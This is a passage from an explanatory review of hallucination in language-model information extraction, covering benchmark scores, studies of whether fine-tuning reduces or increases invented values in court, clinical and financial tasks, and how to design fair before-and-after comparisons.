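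The comparison of meanings flagged 0.7% of the remaining alcohol diagnoses but 37% of the caffeine ones. Many of the unsupported diagnoses came from nearly empty notes, such as "see admission note", for which the model had filled in every category. Real caffeine disorders are rare, so these invented diagnoses made up a large share of the caffeine total.

On the 100 reviewed notes, the judge and the psychologist agreed on 92% of decisions, with an AC1 of 0.91. For extractions without a matching code, they agreed on 88%, with an AC1 of 0.80. The extractor's F1 was 0.82 when scored against the judge's answers and 0.78 when scored against the psychologist's, so the judge was slightly lenient.

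Reviewing only doubtful cases finds errors efficiently, but it can't give an overall rate, because nobody reviewed the notes in which every diagnosis had a matching code. Reviewing a random sample of those notes as well would make it possible to estimate the overall rate. For example, if 10% of extractions are doubtful and 30% of those are unsupported, while 1% of the others are unsupported, the overall rate is 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 3.9%.

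Mahbub and colleagues also tested whether the extracted diagnoses predicted which patients would later receive specialist care. The extracted diagnoses predicted this better than the diagnosis codes, with an AUC of 0.80 against 0.76. AUC is the chance that a prediction ranks a patient who received care above one who didn't. This result shows that the extractions are useful, but not that the notes support them. A model that guessed a disorder from the words "heavy drinker" might predict care well even if the note contained no diagnosis.

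### Rates for current models

*ExtractBench Pro*, published in November 2026, covers some of the strongest current models. Its scores count every kind of error, including omissions, so they aren't hallucination rates.

| System | Average F1 for values | Documents without errors | Average F1 if the location must also be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3 | 59% | 72.2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1 | 61% | 60.3 |
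| LlamaExtract, top tier | 92.7 | 56% | 66.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.8 | 34% | 47.3 |

GPT-6 Astra leads on individual values, and Claude Opus 5.5 leads on documents without errors, though only by two documents in a single run. The time limit affects the results more than that margin does. Each system had three hours per document, and with a 30-minute limit Opus would have had 51% of documents without errors and an F1 of 75.4. LlamaIndex, which sells LlamaExtract, built the test. Its researchers made the documents harder whenever their trial systems did too well, so ordinary paperwork should produce far fewer errors.

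Results on more ordinary material come from slightly older models. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 followed the required format in 99.97% of its responses but got every value right in only 48.6%. In *FIRME* (2026), a study of investor documents, Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5.4-mini on investor calls (3.3% versus 6.6%) but a higher one on documents about S&P 500 companies (7.4% versus 5.87%). The checks in *FIRME* trace quotations and names to the text, but don't test whether the extracted relations follow from it.

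There is only weak evidence that relations are harder to ground than entities (the people, places and things they connect), though they should be, because the source has to support the link as well as the things it joins. In *Knowledge-to-Verification* (2026), two doctoral students checked 200 entities and 200 relations against their source passages and found 97.0% of the entities and 95.5% of the relations consistent. The three-item difference could easily be chance, and relations scored higher than entities in another evaluation in the same study.

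*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) analyses 6,014 extracted triples. It found that 0.65% had no grounding in the source, while in 1.48% the evidence didn't directly state the relation, and in another 0.27% the extraction distorted it. One triple reversed cause and effect. Problems with the relation were nearly three times as common as triples with no grounding, and a check that only tests whether a triple's names appear in the text would miss most of these problems.

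## Do fine-tuned models hallucinate less than base models?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples, and developers often try it when a general model extracts badly. In some studies it cuts hallucinations to a tenth of their former number. In another, it turned a model that almost never invented figures into one that nearly always did. The studies also use "base model" in different ways, and they make three different comparisons:

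- a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text, against the same model after training to follow instructions
- a general instruction-trained model against the same model tuned on an extraction task, such as filling in one particular form
- a general instruction-trained model against the same model tuned on a field, such as finance, with its vocabulary, style and typical tasks

Someone deciding whether to fine-tune a model to read invoices needs evidence about fine-tuning for extraction. Results for pretrained models or for models fine-tuned on financial prose may not apply.

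### From predicting text to following instructions

The best-known figures come from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The base model was the pretrained GPT-3. Contractors wrote example answers to prompts and then ranked competing outputs. A second model learned to predict the rankings, and further training pushed GPT-3 towards outputs that this second model scored highly.

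On tasks where the output should contain only information from the input, labellers found made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

Some of that gap probably has little to do with how well the models read the source. A pretrained model given a document and a request may continue the text instead, for instance by adding another paragraph. GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the task, and an output that ignores the request can easily contain new information. The raters also came from the same pool of about 40 contractors who had supplied the training examples, but a separate group who had supplied none had similar overall preferences, which makes bias less of a worry.

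Instruction training may also teach a model to attend less to the user's document. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) argues that this can happen because many instruction-following examples don't depend on any supplied text, or have answers that the model already knows. The paper proposes marking the examples that do depend on a document, so that the same marker can later prompt the model to rely on one.

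In most later studies, the "base" model has already had instruction training, so InstructGPT's halved hallucination rate is little help in deciding whether to tune a current model further.

### Low-rank fine-tuning

Updating every weight in a large model takes a lot of memory, so several of the studies below use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W as it is and learns a correction to add to it:

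W′ = W + BA

If W is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. B has 4,096 rows and r columns, and A has r rows and 4,096 columns, where r is the rank. With a rank of 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many as W. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (Porwal et al., 2026) used a rank of 64 and trained 1.16% of a Llama 2 model's parameters. A variant called QLoRA also stores W at lower precision.

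Removing the correction restores the base model, which makes before-and-after tests easy. Even a correction with few numbers can change the model's behaviour a lot, as the financial study below shows.

### Tuning a model to extract

Small untuned models tend to fill in every field. In *Scaling Open-Weight Large Language Models for Hydropower Regulatory Information Extraction* (2025), models with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters had a recall of at least 93%, but only 15 to 43% of the values they returned were correct. The paper attributes this to models supplying plausible values when the documents lacked the information.

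Vargas, González Coene and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of LLaMA fine tuning on hallucinations for name entity extraction*, tested whether fine-tuning could reduce hallucination. They worked with Argentine court rulings on traffic accidents, from which insurers want the percentage of physical or psychological disability and the compensation for each injury. A search step selects a passage from the ruling, and a language model extracts the values from it. The search found the right passage only 81 to 83% of the time, so in nearly one request in five the model was asked for values that the passage didn't contain.

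For training, GPT-4 Turbo labelled 278 rulings and people corrected its labels, giving 1,120 samples. Some labels were correct for the ruling but did not appear in the passage the model would see, so the researchers discarded those samples to make a second set of 861. They tuned a copy of each model on each set, using QLoRA with a rank of 8. They call the untuned models "base" versions but do not specify whether these were Meta's pretrained models or its chat models, which could behave very differently when a value is missing.

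The absent-information test used passages from the discarded samples, for which the right answer was to return nothing. Tuning improved LLaMA-2 7B's score by 47.78 percentage points and that of LLaMA-2 70B, which hallucinated little before tuning, by 7.78. These figures equal 43/90 and 7/90, so the test may have had only 90 items, and the larger model's improvement would then be seven answers.

The test passages were also in the first training set, and the paper doesn't specify which tuned copy was tested. The first set paired these passages with values that weren't in them, so training on it should have made a copy invent more values. The cleaner set left out those samples but probably included other passages from the same rulings. Neither overlap obviously explains the improvement, but testing on new rulings would have avoided both.

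Tuning also raised accuracy on ordinary requests, from 61.7% to 79.4% for LLaMA-2 70B. The newer LLaMA-3 8B reached 76.6% without tuning, so switching to it helped nearly as much as tuning the older model. Tuning LLaMA-3 8B added only 2.7 points when it was given the right passages. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest accuracy, at 86.1%, though it may have benefited from labels it helped draft.

The tuned models' recall was lower than their accuracy. Vargas and colleagues take this to mean that the models had become less likely to return a value, and so missed "a substantial part" of the usable information. Fine-tuning may therefore have replaced some hallucinations with omissions.

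They also tried to catch the remaining errors from the model's token probabilities, by flagging an extracted value if any of its tokens had a probability below a threshold. No threshold worked, because some correct values had very low probabilities and some wrong ones had high probabilities.

In *Medical Feature Extraction From Clinical Examination Notes* (Abumelha, AL-Ghamdi and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuning reduced both kinds of error. The notes come from a US medical licensing exam in which students examine actors playing patients. The model receives a student's note on one of ten cases and a list of features to look for, and returns the matching words or nothing. The base model was Mistral Nemo Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, with four to six worked examples in its prompt. These are the errors on 1,839 test notes, in which experts had marked 20,360 features.

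| | Base model with examples | Tuned on 100 notes | Tuned on 700 notes, with a second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated features | 3,081 (15.1%) | 465 (2.3%) | 311 (1.5%) |
| Missing features | 6,376 (31.3%) | 957 (4.7%) | 708 (3.5%) |

The second phase added a penalty for confident mistakes that weighted missed features more heavily than hallucinated ones, but ordinary tuning on 100 notes had already produced 94% of the reduction in hallucinations.

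The denominator for these percentages is the number of features in the notes. If each feature found counts as one claim, the rates per claim returned are roughly 18% for the base model and 1.6% for the final one.

In these results, a "hallucination" is probably real text that the model matched to the wrong feature or that the experts hadn't marked. Every model's output first went through the same program, which kept a feature only if it could match the words to the note, and this should have removed most outright inventions. In a sample of 1,430 features, Abumelha and colleagues found 68 that counted as errors only because the experts had left them unmarked. Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may therefore come from learning how these experts mark notes.

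The training and test notes also cover the same ten cases, so the tuned model was tested on features it had already been trained to find. This is realistic for an organisation that processes one form thousands of times, but the result doesn't show that the model would hallucinate less on a new form.

### Tuning a model on a field

Li and Liu (2026) got very different results in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, where they tuned a model on financial language. Their base model was Mistral-7B-Instruct, which already followed instructions. They tuned one copy on about 1,000 synthetic examples of financial summaries, lists of key points and lists of risks, and another on the same examples plus 500 questions about finance and 2,000 calculations. They asked all three models to summarise 240 texts, some synthetic and some from real company filings.

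Half of the texts contained no absolute amounts, although some had percentages. Any sum of money in summaries of these texts had to be invented.

| Model | Summaries with an invented sum, of 120 |
|---|---|
| Base | 1 (0.8%) |
| Tuned on financial language | 116 (96.7%) |
| Tuned on language, questions and calculations | 108 (90.0%) |

One filing reported that a company's data-centre revenue had risen by 142%. The base model repeated the figure. The copy fine-tuned on financial language wrote that the company had revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13% and operating cash flow of USD 1038 million, none of which was in the text. 97% of this copy's summaries contained "operating cash flow of USD", and 37% contained "USD 3.3 billion". Li and Liu call this *template injection*, meaning that the model has learned what a financial summary usually contains and supplies it regardless of the source.

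The counts came from a pattern-matching program that searched for a number next to a currency marker such as "$" or "USD" and flagged the summary if it couldn't trace the amount to the source. Separate rules covered amounts without a currency marker and vaguer claims such as "revenue increased".

The program raised many false alarms. It flagged 14 of the base model's 40 summaries of real filings with figures, but Li and Liu found the amounts in the filings and attributed the flags to how the program matched formats. The rule for vague claims flagged 33 of the base model's 80 summaries of synthetic texts without amounts, mostly for phrases such as "remained stable" that the model had taken from the source. Judged by that rule alone, the base model would look worse than the copy tuned on financial language, because the rule flagged 17.9% of the base model's summaries and 3.8% of the tuned copy's.

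Correcting these false alarms would not help the tuned models in the comparison, because most of them made the base model look worse than it was. Two people checked a sample of outputs and found that the currency rule had missed 1 of 88 hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7 of 54 clean outputs, 6 of them from the base model. False alarms matter least for texts without amounts, where there is no real figure for the program to misread. The paper's abstract gives an overall rate of 98% for the copy with calculation training, but its tables give 90.8%.

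Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations makes hallucination worse, but the evidence for this is weaker. Overall, the currency rule flagged 82.5% of summaries from the copy tuned on language alone and 90.8% from the copy tuned on all three kinds of data, but the second copy had also seen more examples. To separate the two effects, they trained another copy on 3,500 examples of financial language, and its rate was 64.6%. However, this copy often repeated one sentence until it ran out of space, leaving little room to invent anything. They accept that this lowers its rate, but still use the 26-point gap between 64.6% and 90.8% to measure the harm from the added data, which overstates the harm if the 64.6% is artificially low. On texts without amounts, the copy with calculation training did slightly better.

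The study is about summaries, but the first tuned copy seemed to improve at tasks closer to extraction. Its score on a five-point automatic scale rose from 3.8 to 4.9 for listing key points and from 3.6 to 4.4 for listing risks, but fell from 4.7 to 1.6 for summaries. Each task had only ten texts, and the score combines format with factual accuracy. Still, the results suggest that the same tuning can help when the output has a narrow form and do harm when the model decides what a complete answer includes.

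Other studies of fine-tuning for a particular field ask models to answer from memory. *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues, 2026) compared science-tuned models with the general models they were built from by asking for paragraphs on scientific concepts. The tuned models were less reliable overall, though results varied between pairs of models. Porwal and colleagues tuned a chat model on questions about a software library, then asked it similar questions without supplying the documentation. Neither study included a source text in the prompt, so neither can show whether tuning makes a model more or less faithful to a document.

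### Why tuning can help or harm

The court and financial studies used almost the same fine-tuning technique, QLoRA with a rank of 8 on the same type of layer, so the technique alone can't explain why one found fewer hallucinations and the other found far more. The training data and the task are more likely causes, although the training settings and base models also differed.

**Training on unsupported labels teaches a model to invent details.** Suppose a training set pairs passages like the one about the buses with records compiled from council minutes. Each record gives the council's motive, which the passage doesn't state. The model can't see the minutes, so it can match the records only by guessing the motive, and training rewards correct guesses.

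*A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested this explanation directly, using summaries that doctors had written for patients leaving hospital. Doctors often include things they know that aren't in the section of the record given to the model. Two medical students marked such content in 100 summaries, and the researchers removed or replaced it. They then fine-tuned one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original summaries and another on the cleaned ones.

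The copy tuned on the originals averaged 2.60 hallucinations per summary, against 1.55 for the copy tuned on the cleaned versions. The two copies' summaries were about the same length and missed about as many key facts (3.77 and 3.73), so the second copy didn't improve by writing less. Each average covers only 20 summaries, and the difference is about 1.5 standard errors if we treat the two sets as independent. Both copies summarised the same 20 records, so a paired analysis might give a firmer result.

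Five examples in a prompt may have a similar effect. GPT-4 averaged 0.45 hallucinations with no examples, 0.70 with five original summaries and 0.40 with five cleaned ones, though these differences are small for a sample of 20 summaries. In the court study, training on the cleaner set gave accuracy 9.4 points higher than training on the larger set, whose extra samples had labels that weren't in the passage. This also supports the explanation, though the comparison measured overall accuracy, not hallucination.

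In a newer study on the same kind of hospital record, *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) tuned one base model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in two ways. Clinicians counted the errors in each summary without knowing which model had written it.

| Version of the model | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
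| Untuned | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Tuned on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Tuned to prefer corrected summaries | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Tuning on the clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the total, and the whole increase was in unsupported content. We would expect this if the model had learned to add facts that weren't in its input. The model's summaries also became more fluent and coherent, so a reader judging only by how they read might have preferred them.

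For the other version, a program flagged unsupported content in the model's own summaries and the model revised them. Training then raised the probability of each revised summary relative to the original. This removed two thirds of the unsupported content but none of the contradictions. These figures are counts, so shorter summaries would score better, but the clinicians also rated this version's summaries as more relevant than the untuned model's.

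Training on "not stated" examples, where the passage lacks the requested fact and the label is blank, may teach a model when to return nothing. The clinical-feature task allows blank answers, while Li and Liu's calculation examples didn't show when to leave a number out. This difference is consistent with the results, but neither study tested whether it explains them. Vargas and colleagues considered relabelling their discarded samples as empty but decided against it, so their improvement came without those examples. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same documents and include "not stated" examples for only one.

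**Narrow tuning can undo earlier training.** Mistral-7B-Instruct almost never invented sums before its financial tuning, so the tuning clearly undid some of its earlier training. The study doesn't show whether the cause was the narrow range of tasks or the content of the examples. *InstructReplay* (2026) found a similar loss after tuning three instruction-trained models on 9,600 question–answer pairs. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the tuned models began to answer in a single sentence and to break instructions about format. Models whose answers shortened more also tended to lose more accuracy at following instructions. This is good evidence that narrow tuning can damage earlier training, but *InstructReplay* didn't measure hallucination.

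**Fine-tuning has less room to improve a stronger base model.** In the court study, tuning helped the 7-billion-parameter model far more than the 70-billion one. Seethakantha and colleagues also tried their preference tuning on two smaller models. Llama-3.2-3B went from 26 hallucinations to 13, but Gemma-3-4B only went from 15 to 13. This is partly because a model that starts with fewer errors has fewer to remove. None of these studies varied only the strength of the base model, and a restrained base model also has more room to get worse, as the financial results show.

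**Tuning changes how much a model relies on the text.** *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) summarises work by Goyal and colleagues, who found that a model relies more on memory after training on answers it already knows, and less after training on examples with changed facts. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), tuning the chat model Vicuna-7B on tasks that depend on a supplied text made it more faithful to the text, but its score for following instructions fell by 37.9%. An extractor needs to be faithful and to follow instructions, because the instructions define the fields.

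*Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models trained with more supporting text became more accurate when the test supplied such text, but generally less accurate when the text was missing or contradicted the right answer. For extraction, lower accuracy when the text contradicts the right answer may be an improvement, because the output should match the source even when the source is wrong.

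### Designing a fair comparison

Giving both models the same brief instruction puts the base model at a disadvantage, because the tuned model has already learned the rules of the task from its training examples. *A Multi-level Information Integration Framework for Physically Verifiable Fault Diagnosis* (2026) compared a tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the same model untuned, under three prompts: a 28-token instruction, a full set of eight rules, and the rules plus an example report. None of the untuned model's reports followed the required format with the short prompt, but all of them did with the rules.

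Even so, no prompt matched tuning on the study's strict measure of faithfulness, which is better evidence for tuning than a comparison with the short prompt alone. Raters didn't know which model had written each report, and a second rater checked the faithfulness counts. Running the tuned model with the longer prompts too would show whether the rules and the tuning help independently.

Everything else about the two runs should match, including the passages, the length limit and the method of choosing tokens (usually taking the most probable one each time). If the tuned model runs at reduced precision, the base model should too.

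Test documents should be new to the tuned model. Splitting a collection by passage isn't enough, because passages from the same document can end up in both the training and test sets. A second test set with a different extraction form or a different kind of document would show whether the model has learned to extract only what the source supports or only to fill in one form.

The test needs some fields that the document gives values for and some that it doesn't. *ExtractBench* distinguishes a field that the model marks as empty from one that is missing from the output. This helps when comparing the two kinds of model because a base model may drop a field through poor formatting, while a fine-tuned one marks it "not stated". A scorer might credit both outputs when the document has no value, but only the explicit answer shows that the model addressed the field.

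Fine-tuning changes style as well as content, so raters in a blind comparison will soon notice if one model writes one short sentence and the other a paragraph. Testers should therefore put the claims in the same form before shuffling them. An automatic checker may also have different error rates for the two models, as the currency rule did in the financial study.

A search for repeated values is easy to add. If "USD 3.3 billion" appears in the output for a third of unrelated documents, the model is not getting it from the sources. Li and Liu suggest treating any figure that appears in more than 10% of outputs as a warning, whatever the input.

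Since both models answer the same requests, the analysis should compare them request by request. Suppose 400 requests are for information that is not in the source text, and the base model invents a value for 40 of them while the tuned model does so for 24.

| | Tuned model invents | Tuned model returns "not stated" |
|---|---|---|
| **Base model invents** | 16 | 24 |
| **Base model returns "not stated"** | 8 | 352 |

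Only the 32 requests on which the models differ show which is better. McNemar's test, which Li and Liu also used, compares the two kinds of difference:

χ² = (24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 8

If the models were equally likely to invent a value, a difference this large would occur about once in 200 tests. When there are several requests per document, resampling whole documents is safer.

The comparison should also cover requests that the documents do answer. Suppose there are 1,600 of these, and the tuned model misses 120 values while the base model misses 60. Tuning has prevented 16 invented values but caused 60 more omissions. That tradeoff could be good for a database that no one will check but bad for a list of a patient's allergies, where a missing entry can do as much harm as a false one.
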